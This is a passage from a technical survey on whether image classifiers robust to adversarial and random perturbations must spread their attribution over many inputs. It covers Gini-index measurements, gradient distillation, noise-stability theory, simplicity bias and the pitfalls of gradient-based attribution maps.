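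loss on the attacked image − λ·cos(g, g'),

where g is the main network's gradient for the correct class, g' is the fixed network's gradient, and λ sets the strength of the pull. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. The method therefore pulls the shape of the gradient toward the more even one that ordinary training produces, and it puts no direct pressure on the gradient's size.

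The table gives the results on ImageNet-100. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy under attack with AutoAttack, a strong standard combination of attacks, at an l_infinity budget of 8/255. For the last column, they summed the attribution within 16 × 16 pixel blocks before computing the index.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Gini index, pixels | Gini index, blocks |
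|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.32% | 0% | 0.544 | 0.328 |
| Adversarial | 70.74% | 33.28% | 0.933 | 0.565 |
| Distillation, λ = 1 | 71.42% | 33.02% | 0.834 | 0.557 |
| Distillation, λ = 2 | 71.92% | 32.28% | 0.737 | 0.554 |
| Distillation, λ = 3 | 72.10% | 31.82% | 0.705 | 0.536 |
| Distillation, λ = 4 | 72.18% | 31.20% | 0.694 | 0.532 |

At λ = 4, the network lost about 2 percentage points of accuracy under attack and gained 1.4 on unaltered images. The index fell from 0.933 to 0.694, closing 61% of the gap to the ordinarily trained network. This is equivalent to spreading the attribution equally over 31% of the inputs instead of just under 7%. Distillation also reduced the error rate under noise on the important pixels from about 70% to about 10%. At λ = 2 and above, the network withstood this noise better than the ordinarily trained one.

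One such network is enough to show that l_infinity robustness at this level doesn't require an index of 0.933. This is possible because the effect of an l_infinity attack depends on the gradient's l_1 norm (the dual norm), which is a total over the inputs and doesn't depend on how it is distributed among them. Adversarial training reduced this norm to 1.94% of its value after ordinary training, and with distillation at λ = 4 it was 2.00%. The robustness came from a gradient about fifty times smaller, and the concentration was mostly an avoidable side effect.

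Noise on a limited set of pixels behaves differently. If independent noise with standard deviation σ hits k pixels, the score of a linear classifier changes by a random amount with variance

σ² · Σ w_i², summed over those pixels.

If the absolute weights of these k pixels add up to C, the variance is σ²·C² when all the weight is on one pixel and σ²·C²/k when it is spread equally. With 100 pixels, equal weights make the typical disturbance ten times smaller, because independent errors mostly cancel. Chen and colleagues approximate the variance for networks by applying the same formula to the gradient. An even gradient therefore protects better against noise than a concentrated one with the same l_1 norm, and to first order it is no less robust to l_infinity perturbations.

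### Pixels and regions

Distillation did much less to spread attribution over the image as a whole. The index for blocks fell only from 0.565 to 0.532, which is 14% of the way back to its value under ordinary training. When Chen and colleagues used the attribution method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, the index rose from 0.594 to 0.700. The network no longer relied on isolated pixels, but the important pixels were still clustered in a few regions, such as a bird's wings.

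This may be why attribution could be made more even with so little loss. Neighboring pixels carry much the same information, so a network can divide its reliance among them without using weaker evidence. Spreading reliance to other regions could force it to use inputs that an l_infinity attacker can more easily exploit, like the 99 weak inputs in the earlier example. The experiment doesn't show how much robustness would be lost by doing so.

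It also explains why distillation helped less against colored squares than against noise. A square changes all its pixels in a coordinated way, so their effects can add up, whereas the effects of noise would cancel. One term in Chen and colleagues' expression for such a change contains the squared sum of the weights, (Σ w_i)², which can stay large even when the weights are equal. At λ = 1, the average Σ w_i² in the covered regions fell from 1.12 to 0.76, but the average squared sum rose from 8.75 to 9.44, and the error rate under black squares fell only from 32.3% to 31.5%. Both quantities fell and the error rate dropped substantially only at higher λ.

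Some of the improvement under noise may come from relying on different pixels rather than from spreading attribution more evenly, because the method copies the direction of another network's gradient, which determines both. Training with a penalty on the Gini index itself, without a second network, would test the effect of evenness more directly.

### When the more concentrated network is harder to fool

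On CIFAR-100, the link between concentration and fragility did not hold. Adversarial training again made attribution more concentrated, but the adversarially trained network withstood both noise and squares on its important pixels better than the ordinary one. The table shows the error rates under squares of each color. Duan and colleagues had used CutOut, an established technique that covers random parts of the training images, as a remedy.

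| Data | Training | Gini index | Black squares | Gray squares | White squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 0.530 | 56.2% | 36.1% | 52.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 0.666 | 40.5% | 18.0% | 40.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial with CutOut | 0.665 | 12.6% | 17.6% | 40.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Distillation, λ = 4 | 0.603 | 38.6% | 17.2% | 39.1% |
| ImageNet-100 | Ordinary | 0.544 | 17.6% | 8.3% | 13.7% |
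| ImageNet-100 | Adversarial | 0.933 | 32.3% | 10.9% | 40.8% |
| ImageNet-100 | Adversarial with CutOut | 0.924 | 21.2% | 10.1% | 39.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | Distillation, λ = 4 | 0.694 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 24.2% |

The size of the gradient offers a simple explanation for the CIFAR-100 result. Adversarial training made the gradient's l_1 norm about 42 times smaller. Concentration also rose from 0.530 to 0.666, which partly offsets this reduction. But that rise is equivalent to going from equal shares across 47% of the inputs to equal shares across 33%, which increases the typical effect of noise by only about a fifth. For noise to do more harm than before, the network's margins would have had to shrink by a large factor.

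The same reasoning makes the ImageNet-100 result harder to explain than Duan and colleagues' hypothesis suggests. In the regions covered by the squares, the average Σ w_i² was 166 for the ordinary network and 1.12 for the adversarially trained one. Independent noise there should therefore move the ordinary network's score about twelve times as much, despite its more even gradient. Yet the adversarially trained network made more errors under noise on its important pixels. Chen and colleagues point to the ordinary network's higher starting confidence. It averaged 96.7% on correct answers, compared with 77.1% for the adversarially trained network, so a larger disturbance was needed to change its decisions. That may well be part of the explanation, but noise this strong also changes an image too much for the gradient to describe the score accurately.

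The comparison between ordinary and adversarial training is weak evidence about concentration, because the gradient's size, its shape and the margin all change together. The comparison between adversarial training with and without distillation is better evidence. On ImageNet-100, the gradient's size stayed nearly constant and confidence rose only from 77.1% to 78.5%, while the gradient's shape changed a lot and the damage from noise fell sharply.

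CutOut is a second counterexample. On CIFAR-100, it cut the error rate under black squares from 40.5% to 12.6% without changing the Gini index. The improvement was apparently specific to black squares, since gray and white ones did as much damage as before. A classifier can thus become robust to a specific large change without spreading its attribution.

Distillation didn't work everywhere. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the l_1 norm of the gradient by more than half, although the cosine wasn't supposed to affect the gradient's size. Chen and colleagues warn that distillation may make the network less robust there. A smaller gradient should improve robustness if the margins stay the same, so the margins probably shrank too. On TinyImageNet at λ = 4, the Gini index fell from 0.578 to 0.536, but average confidence dropped from 51.7% to 40.6%. Robustness to noise on the important pixels still improved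 more on TinyImageNet than on CIFAR-100, where the gains were minor.

### Networks trained to withstand sparse changes

All these networks were trained against dense attacks. The claim that a robust classifier must rely on many inputs concerns sparse attacks, so networks trained against attacks that change a few pixels a lot should be the most informative. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced an l_0 attack called PGD_0 and used it for adversarial training. On MNIST, the networks that best withstood l_0 attacks were trained against l_0 or l_2 attacks, not l_infinity attacks. This is expected from the dual norms, because l_infinity training does not particularly push a network's largest gradient entries to be small.

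Training of this kind is difficult. In the other norms, the midpoint between two allowed changes is also allowed. In l_0 it may not be, because the midpoint between changing one pixel and changing another changes both. Attackers and defenders therefore can't simply follow the gradient and expect to stay within the limit on changed pixels. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) finds that the loss is also much more jagged for l_0 attacks than for l_1, l_2 or l_infinity attacks. Training with attacks that take little compute can then lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network resists the attack it trains on but remains vulnerable to stronger ones.

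Weak attacks have misled researchers about how robust such networks are. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) tested a network trained with PGD_0 against attacks that could change 20 pixels. The network's accuracy was 62.8% under the weakest attack and 2.4% under the strongest. Any study of how attribution relates to sparse robustness would have to use the strong attacks, or it would count fragile networks as robust. According to *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, the most effective defenses train on the stronger attack that *Sparse-PGD* introduced.

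No published study appears to have measured how concentrated attribution is in image networks trained against l_0 or l_1 attacks, or against attacks in several norms at once. Based on the dual norms, training against l_1 attacks should make the gradient more even. Training against l_1 and l_infinity attacks together should keep both the gradient's largest entry and the total size of its entries small. Results from the distilled networks suggest that these two aims are largely compatible, at least among neighboring pixels.

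The prediction for l_0 attacks is less certain. An l_0 attacker can change a pixel from black to white, but the gradient describes only the effect of small changes. A network might resist these attacks by ignoring extreme values, as truncation does, and its gradient could then be zero for some of the inputs that support its decision. Measuring attribution in such a network would require integrated gradients or input removal as well as the plain gradient. A fair test would be to train the same architecture on the same images against each kind of attack, with budgets chosen to give similar accuracy on unaltered images, and then compare the Gini indices. Everything needed for this experiment is available, and its result would bear more directly on the claim than any of the measurements on l_infinity-trained networks.

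## Does withstanding random noise or a change of data require spreading?

An attacker picks the most damaging change, while random noise pushes some inputs toward the right answer and others away from it. Averaging over many inputs lets these pushes cancel, so noise might favor relying on the inputs evenly, but two calculations with majority votes give opposite answers on whether it does.

Suppose the inputs are independent random bits, and noise flips each one with probability 1%. A function that copies one bit changes its output 1% of the time, compared with about 6.4% for a majority vote over many bits.

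Suppose 11 inputs are copies of the correct label, and each is independently wrong 10% of the time. A classifier that uses only one copy is wrong 10% of the time. A majority vote is wrong only if at least six copies are wrong, which happens about 0.03% of the time.

The calculation with random bits measures stability, meaning whether the output stays the same under noise. There is no correct answer to compare the output with, and a function that always outputs yes would be perfectly stable. The calculation with copies measures how well a classifier recovers a hidden label.

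The data also differ, which matters as much. Random votes are often nearly tied, so a few flips can change the result, whereas copies of a label mostly agree. To separate the two effects, the table uses 11 inputs throughout and also reports stability on the copies.

| Inputs | Measured rate | One input | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bits | Output changes under 1% flips | 1% | 2.6% |
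| Copies of the label, 10% wrong | Output is wrong | 10% | 0.03% |
| Copies of the label, 10% wrong | Output changes under a further 1% flips | 1% | 0.02% |

On the copies, the majority vote is about fifty times as stable as a single input. Spreading therefore reduces stability when the inputs are unrelated and increases it when they carry the same information.

Both cases come from the theory of voting. Condorcet showed in 1785 that if each voter independently picks the better alternative with the same probability, greater than one half, then a majority is more likely to be right with a larger odd number of voters. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* introduces noise stability as the same set-up with voters who are "completely uninformed".

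### Majority is stablest, but only among functions without a dominant input

O'Donnell (2014), in *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions*, imagines voting machines that misrecord each vote with probability δ. As the number of random voters grows, the probability that these errors change the majority's choice approaches

(1/π)·arccos(1 − 2δ),

which is 6.4% for δ = 0.01. For small δ this is roughly (2/π)·√δ, so machines that make a quarter as many errors only halve the risk. More voters don't help either. The winner's lead among n random votes is of order √n, and the errors shift the count by an amount of order √(δn), so the ratio of the two doesn't depend on n. A two-level vote, in which many large states each elect a winner by majority and the states then vote, is less stable still. Its result changes about 16% of the time.

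No balanced function is more stable than one that copies a single bit. Any function with inputs and outputs of +1 and −1 can be written as a polynomial whose squared coefficients add up to 1, and if the function is balanced, the polynomial has no constant term. Noise multiplies the contribution of a term with s inputs by (1 − 2δ)^s, so the correlation between the outputs before and after the noise is at most 1 − 2δ. The output therefore changes with probability at least δ. To reach this minimum, every term must contain just one input, and the only such functions copy or reverse a single bit.

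*Noise stability of functions with low influences* (Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz, 2008) proves the "majority is stablest" theorem: among balanced functions in which every input has low influence, none is appreciably more stable than a majority vote over many bits. More exactly, for any noise rate and tolerance, there is a limit on influence below which no balanced function exceeds majority's stability by more than the tolerance. This limit excludes the function that copies one input bit, which would otherwise be a counterexample.

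On random bits, a balanced classifier in which each input has very little influence changes its output at least about 6.4% of the time under 1% noise, over six times the rate for a classifier that uses only one input. *Robust Optimality of Gaussian Noise Stability* (2012) shows that the only low-influence classifiers that come close to this bound are close to weighted majorities.

Among weighted votes, however, equal weights are nearly the least stable choice. Peres's *Noise Stability of Weighted Majority* bounds how often noise can change the result of any weighted vote. As the noise becomes small, this bound approaches √(π/2), or about 1.25, times the rate for equal weights. Shifting weight onto a few inputs can make the result change much less often.

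Language models seem to concentrate their attribution on relatively few inputs. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, measured the average size of the gradient for each of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) in GPT-2, Gemma and RoBERTa. Only five to ten tokens had a large influence, although every token had some. The first and last tokens were consistently the most influential, so part of this concentration reflects position rather than meaning.

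### When the label depends on clean inputs

Recovering a label from noisy inputs doesn't always require a majority vote. Suppose the label is "yes" when an odd number of four random bits are on, and noise flips each bit with probability 1%. A classifier that applies this rule to the noisy bits is right 96% of the time, while one that ignores any of the four does no better than chance. An accurate classifier therefore needs all four bits, even though flipping any one of them changes its output.

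The best rule for noisy inputs can also differ from the rule that produced the labels. Suppose the label is yes when at least two of four random bits are on, and noise flips each bit with probability 32%. If exactly one bit is on after the noise, there is a 54% chance that at least two were on originally, so the classifier should answer yes. It should answer no only when all four noisy bits are off.

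In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the networks behind language models, on noisy inputs to learn 3,200 random functions, each depending on five to eight bits. The transformers reached nearly the best possible accuracy on noisy inputs but usually failed on clean ones, because the best rule for noisy inputs was less sensitive than the target function. They succeeded only where the two nearly coincided. The two are identical in special cases, such as a majority vote over an odd number of bits. Copying one bit is more stable than such a vote, but when the vote covers many bits, that bit matches its result barely more than half the time.

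### Gaussian noise on a linear classifier

Pixels and sensor readings usually pick up small errors of varying size instead of flips. If independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ hits every input, a linear score changes by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation σ·‖w‖_2. A decision with margin m flips with probability

Φ(−m / (σ·‖w‖_2)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. The fraction is the l_2 flipping distance divided by σ. Robustness to this noise is therefore l_2 robustness under another name, so it doesn't settle whether the weights are concentrated.

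Averaging helps if the margin it gains outweighs the noise it adds. If σ is 1 in the earlier example, which has one input of strength 1 and 99 of strength 0.1, a classifier that uses only the strong input flips 15.9% of the time. With equal weights on all 100 inputs the rate is 13.8%, and with weights equal to the strengths it is 7.9%. With only ten weak inputs, however, equal weights raise the rate to 27.3%, because the ten add as much noise as ten strong inputs would but only a tenth of the signal. Weights proportional to the strengths avoid this problem because each extra input then increases the l_2 distance.

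In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier that averages 10,000 weak inputs is almost always wrong when an attacker shifts every input by 0.06. Adding independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 to every input instead lowers the classifier's accuracy only from 99.87% to 99.86%.

Averaging also depends on the noise being independent. Suppose 100 inputs all have strength 1 and σ is 1. The average of all 100 almost never flips under independent noise. If the noise on any two inputs has a correlation of r, perhaps because a change of lighting affects every pixel, the average of n inputs has noise variance

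σ²·(r + (1 − r)/n).

With r = 0.25, the average of 100 inputs flips 2.4% of the time, and adding more inputs cannot bring the rate below 2.3%.

Natural corruptions such as blur and fog are rarely independent across pixels, so these formulas don't predict how they affect a network's accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, tested a related idea in hidden units. A unit is class-selective if it responds much more strongly to one class than to the others. They added a term to the training loss that raised or lowered this selectivity in ResNet-18 networks trained on TinyImageNet. Lowering it increased average accuracy on corrupted images from 13.5% to 17%, with gains on all 15 types of corruption, but made the networks more vulnerable to worst-case attacks. Conversely, training against attacks made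 the units more selective.

This resembles the trade-off between averaging and concentration, but it concerns units rather than inputs. A unit can draw on thousands of pixels even if it responds to a single class, or on a handful even if it responds equally to every class. Leavitt and Morcos did not measure how the networks' attribution was spread across pixels.

### Relying on one easy cue

A classifier can also fail because its data come from a new setting, such as another hospital, camera or year. Its accuracy then depends on whether the patterns it learned still go with the same labels. Such a pattern, or cue, may occupy one input dimension or thousands.

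Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that ordinary training leaves networks dependent on too few cues. Networks tend to learn the simplest cue that works and ignore others that would work just as well, which is called simplicity bias. If the simple cue fails, the network has no other cue to use. In their synthetic data, a classifier that averaged d separate cues would have a margin of order √d, and an l_2 attacker would need to disturb a fixed fraction of them.

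Shah and colleagues tested this on images made by stacking a handwritten digit on a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to tell the classes apart. GoogLeNet, a standard image network, was right 95.4% of the time when trained on the photographs alone. But when trained on the stacked images, it and three other networks relied entirely on the digit. Randomly swapping the photographs between images had no effect on their predictions, while swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.

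In another test, the data contained one simple cue and 249 complex ones, and a network with 2,000 hidden units used only the simple one. Networks relied on the simple cue even when it was less accurate. When it was right 95% of the time and the complex cues were always right, the networks reached only about 95% accuracy. Without the simple cue, they learned the complex ones and reached 100%. Neither adversarial training nor combining several networks made them use the complex cues.

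This is good evidence that training can neglect useful cues, but it doesn't show concentrated attribution. Shah and colleagues rotated their synthetic data at random, so the simple cue was a weighted sum of all the input dimensions. A network that relies on that cue alone has a gradient in a random direction, with a Gini index of about 0.41. Its attribution would look more evenly spread by that index than that of Chen and colleagues' ordinarily trained photograph classifiers, although changing one cue can make it misclassify.

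*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also questions how complete the neglect is. It returns to the stacked images and treats the top-ranked components in a spectral analysis as a network's most important features. By this method, networks generally do attend to the photograph. That would mean they learn something about the second cue, though they may not use it in their decisions.

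### Dropping the cues that change

Work on invariant prediction seems to lead to the opposite advice. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) observe that predictions based on the causes of an outcome generally keep working when someone intervenes on the predictors or changes the environment, while predictions based on variables that are only correlated with the outcome can fail badly. They therefore look for sets of predictors that are equally accurate across different settings. A classifier built this way may use fewer inputs than an ordinary one, because it leaves out cues that help in the training data but vary between settings.

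*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) turned the idea into a test called Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell low digits from high ones. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so the shape of the digit predicts the label only 75% of the time. Each digit is colored red or green. As *Fishr* (2021) describes the set-up, color agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training source and 80% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test data. The table shows the accuracies that follow from these numbers if the two training sources supply equal amounts of data.

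| Cues used | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Color | 85% | 10% |
| Shape | 75% | 75% |
| Both, with equal votes and a coin toss for ties | 80% | 42.5% |
| Both, weighted for the training data | 85% | 10% |

Relying on both color and shape gives little protection. With weights that suit the training data, the classifier follows color whenever the two cues disagree, so it predicts as if it were using color alone. Weighting the cues equally works better on the test data, but still far worse than using shape alone. Dropping color needn't concentrate attribution on fewer pixels, however, because shape and color occupy the same part of the image.

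In both lines of work, relying on an unstable cue is dangerous, and they differ mainly in what the designer knows. A designer who knows which cue will fail should drop it, while one who doesn't can hedge by using several, provided they don't all fail together. If each of 11 cues has an independent 10% chance of reversing in a new data source, then by the same calculation as before, a majority vote fails in only 0.03% of new sources.

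The amount of training data affects which cue a network learns. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The length of a description is the fixed number of bits needed to describe a cue, plus extra bits for each case that the cue predicts imperfectly. Suppose a shortcut needs 100 bits plus 0.5 bits per case, while a stable cue needs 600 bits plus 0.1 bits per case. The stable cue gives the shorter description after 500/0.4 = 1,250 cases. If a complicated but unstable cue needs 5,600 bits and no extra bits per case, it gives the shortest description after 5,000/0.1 = 50,000 cases.

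Simplicity bias therefore leads networks to unstable shortcuts when data are scarce, but it can also keep them from using complicated unstable cues until data are plentiful. Marty and colleagues tested this on a version of Colored MNIST with watermarks as the complicated cue. The predicted and observed points at which networks switched cues had a correlation of 0.976. In their model, each candidate classifier uses a single type of cue, but the trained networks moved gradually from one type to the next and used a mixture in between.

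Using only stable cues can reduce accuracy even when the designer can identify them. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, note that plain training frequently beats invariant methods on realistic benchmarks, because stable cues usually can't be identified from the available data and may predict poorly. In their skin-cancer example, two causes of the disease remain safe to use when patients' skin tones change, one symptom becomes unreliable, and a second symptom may or may not be affected. Leaving out the second symptom is safer, but loses useful information if that symptom is stable.

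A few labeled cases from the new source can be enough to choose among candidate sets. For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that n such cases are enough to exploit the best of several sets if their errors differ by more than about log(number of candidates)/n, given enough data from the old source and a limited shift in the inputs. If the difference is smaller, no method can reliably do so. Large changes in the data source tend to produce large differences in error, so knowledge of causes is most useful when the source changes a lot.

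Recent results on tabular data are more favorable to stable cues. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) searches for sets of inputs whose average loss is low and varies little between settings, and reports better predictions on new data than competing methods. *CAFE* (2026) uses approximate causal knowledge to construct new inputs from existing ones. Under artificial shifts, its performance fell only a third to a quarter as much as that of the strongest correlation-based methods, but those shifts were designed to leave the causal mechanism intact, which favors a causal method. In a harder test with three real shifts (California to Texas, California to Ohio, and 2014 to 2018), CAFE kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its original performance. In two of the three, a competitor that constructed its inputs from correlations did worse than the raw inputs.

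A classifier may also need different training to handle new data than to withstand attacks. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) varied the strength of simplicity bias in CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. The models that were most accurate on images from new sources had a different strength of bias from those that best withstood adversarial attacks.

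## Can concentration of attribution be used to judge robustness?

A failed attack doesn't prove that a classifier is robust, and designing a stronger attack is often non-obvious and time-consuming, according to *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022). Judging robustness by the Gini index of an attribution map would be much easier, but it requires the map to reflect what the decision relies on. The map can fail to do this in several ways.

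### Identical decisions, different maps

Most neural classifiers compute one score per class and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Softmax divides e^(score) for each class by the sum of e^(score) over all classes. With two classes, A and B, this gives

probability of A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(f_A − f_B))),

so only the difference between the scores matters. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out the consequence. Anyone can add the same function g(x) to every class score without changing any probability, but the gradient of each score changes by ∇g, which can be anything.

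The table shows two classifiers before and after such an addition. All four inputs equal 1, and B's score starts at 0.

| A's original score | Added to both scores | Gradient of A's score | Gini index | Gradient of f_A − f_B | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 | nothing | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 |
| x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 | 96·x_1 | (97, 1, 1, 1) | 0.72 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 |
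| 4·x_1 | nothing | (4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.75 | (4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.75 |
| 4·x_1 | 4·(x_2 + x_3 + x_4) | (4, 4, 4, 4) | 0 | (4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.75 |

So a classifier that uses its inputs evenly can appear concentrated, and one that uses a single input can appear perfectly even. Switching to another attribution method doesn't help. Integrated gradients, removal and the Shapley value all give (97, 1, 1, 1) for A's score in the second row when the baseline is zero, because removing x_1 lowers that score by 97. Removing x_1 also lowers B's score by 96, but a map of A's score doesn't show this.

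Adding g to both f_A and f_B doesn't change the difference f_A − f_B, because g cancels. With more classes, the margin is unchanged for the same reason. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss doesn't change either. With two classes, it equals the gradient of the difference multiplied by a single number, so each input has the same share of the attribution in both gradients.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on VGG19, a standard image network. The alteration strongly distorted the heatmaps of single pre-softmax scores but didn't change the network's probabilities or the heatmaps of the softmax output.

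This matters even for networks that nobody has tampered with. Cross-entropy depends only on the probabilities, so it does not constrain a term added equally to every class score. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the attribution maps of ordinary networks look sensible because a class score also reflects how typical an image is of its class. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, gradients became more structured when training strengthened this link and less structured when training weakened it. They recommend tracking probabilities or accuracy instead of scores when testing a map by deleting pixels.

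The margin's gradient can still mislead. Adding 0.001·sin(1000·x_1) to the margin changes it by at most 0.001, but changes its gradient by up to 1. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) reports that merging a text classifier with a second network left its predictions nearly unchanged but shifted the gradient onto the first word or onto stop words such as "the". Integrated gradients was the attribution method least affected.

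Even integrated gradients can fail. Suppose the ripple is 0.001·sin(1000·(x_1 − x_2)), both inputs equal 1 and the baseline is zero. The two inputs stay equal along the path, so the ripple adds 1 to the first input's attribution and subtracts 1 from the second's, although it never changes the margin by more than 0.001. Removal and the Shapley value are safer here because they use only differences between actual scores, and the ripple can change each difference by at most 0.002.

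### Gradients that vanish

A defense masks its gradients if they aren't useful for finding an attack. Consider a classifier that averages 100 inputs, all equal to 1, and answers yes if the average is above 0.5. Before averaging, it rounds 99 of the inputs to the nearest whole number. The gradient is 0.01 for the input it doesn't round and 0 for the rest, so the Gini index is 0.99. Yet setting any one of the 100 inputs to 0 lowers the average by 0.01. An attacker can overturn the decision by shifting every input down by 0.51, compared with 0.5 without the rounding. The rounding therefore concentrates the attribution on one input but makes the classifier hardly any more robust.

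In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) get around operations like rounding by running the classifier unchanged but computing the gradient as if the operation were replaced by a smooth approximation. In the example, treating the rounded inputs as unrounded gives all 100 inputs a gradient of 0.01, so the attack works again and the attribution map is even again.

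"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Its attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Without additional adversarial training, four of the seven fell to 0% accuracy under attack, and the others kept 5%, 9% and 55%. Standard adversarial training was one of the two defenses that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and its CIFAR-10 network kept 47%.

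Athalye and colleagues also list signs of masking:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the gradient do better than attacks with access.
- Random search finds successful changes where the gradient doesn't.
- A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate, or even an unlimited budget leaves some decisions standing.

Each of these is also a reason to distrust a gradient map of the same classifier.

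### Gradients on pixels that don't matter

Nobody knows for certain which pixels a network uses in real photographs, so Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built BlockMNIST, a data set in which they did know. Each image stacks a handwritten 0 or 1 and a meaningless square pattern in random order. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the square changed almost none of their predictions.

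Even so, the gradients of ordinarily trained networks highlighted the square as well as the digit, while those of networks trained against l_2 attacks highlighted only the digit. When the digit was on top in every image, the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted only the digit too. Shah and colleagues conclude that an ordinary network's gradient also marks places where the digit appears in other images, which they call feature leakage.

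They prove that this happens in a simplified setting, for very wide networks with one hidden layer. The smallest version has ten inputs, five of which can carry the signal. In each example, one of these five is +1 or −1, matching the class, and all other inputs are 0. An ordinary network's gradient was the same size for all five, whichever one held the signal. After training against l_infinity attacks with a budget of 0.35, the gradient clearly stood out at the input that held the signal.

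It is reasonable, however, to use the ordinary gradient to judge robustness, because an attacker can write something into an empty input, and a classifier that would react to it is vulnerable there. Two simple classifiers show this. One adds up the five inputs. The other first moves each input 0.35 toward zero, stopping at zero, and then adds them up. The table shows a case whose signal is +1.

| Classifier | Gini index of the gradient | l_infinity distance | l_1 distance |
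|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.5 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Sum after shrinking | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.65 |

The second classifier has a more concentrated gradient than the first. It withstands a dense change twice as large, but only a smaller sparse change. Gradient times input does not distinguish the two classifiers, because it assigns all the attribution to the input with the signal in both cases, giving a Gini index of 0.9 for each.

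Shah and colleagues also tested real images. They kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, trained a new network on what was left and measured its accuracy, then did the same with the pixels that had the smallest gradients. When the gradients came from ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients gave higher accuracy whenever fewer than 40% of pixels were kept. When the gradients came from networks trained against l_2 or l_infinity attacks, the pixels with the largest gradients gave higher accuracy no matter how many were kept, and the gap widened with the attack budget used in training.

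The retrained network shows what information the pixels contain, which may not be the information the original network used. But l_2 training improved the maps here, and it didn't concentrate them in Lunk and colleagues' experiments. So robust training can make a map more accurate about where the evidence lies without making it more concentrated.

### The index depends on the method and the scale

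*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) compares six attribution methods on six image networks. The table shows the results for one network, the vision transformer ViT-Base. Entropy is divided by its maximum, so 1 means the attribution is spread perfectly evenly. Overlap is the area shared by the map and the object, divided by the total area they cover.

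| Method | Gini index | Entropy | Overlap with the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies) | 0.648 | 0.998 | 0.115 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 0.697 | 0.998 | 0.066 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.700 | 0.998 | 0.054 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.819 | 0.998 | 0.037 |
| ERIG (the method they propose) | 0.841 | 0.823 | 0.120 |
| IDGI (weights by squared gradients) | 0.930 | 0.921 | 0.007 |

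Every row uses the same network, so robustness is constant, but the Gini index ranges from 0.648 to 0.930. That difference is nearly three quarters of the rise that adversarial training produced on ImageNet-100. Raising ERIG's temperature setting spreads the attribution more evenly, so the user partly decides how concentrated the map will be.

The measures also rank the methods differently. IDGI is the most concentrated method on five of the six networks by the Gini index, while ERIG is the most concentrated on all six by entropy. Part of this difference may arise because Myana and colleagues computed entropy from a grayscale rendering of the map and the Gini index from a different rendering.

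The Gini index and entropy don't depend on where pixels are, so scrambling a map's pixels doesn't change either one, as Myana and colleagues note. IDGI had the lowest overlap with the object on every network despite its high Gini index. Low overlap doesn't prove a map wrong, because a network may rely on the background, but a map of the object and a map of scattered specks can have the same Gini index.

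The damage some attackers can do depends on where the pixels with high attribution are. Suppose 1,000 pixels of a 100 × 100 image share all the attribution equally, which gives a Gini index of 0.9 across pixels. If they form a solid patch that exactly fills ten blocks of 10 × 10 pixels, the index across blocks is also 0.9. If every block contains ten of them, the index across blocks is 0. An attacker who can change any 100 pixels can reach 10% of the attribution in either image. An attacker limited to a sticker the size of one block can reach 10% in the first image but only 1% in the second.

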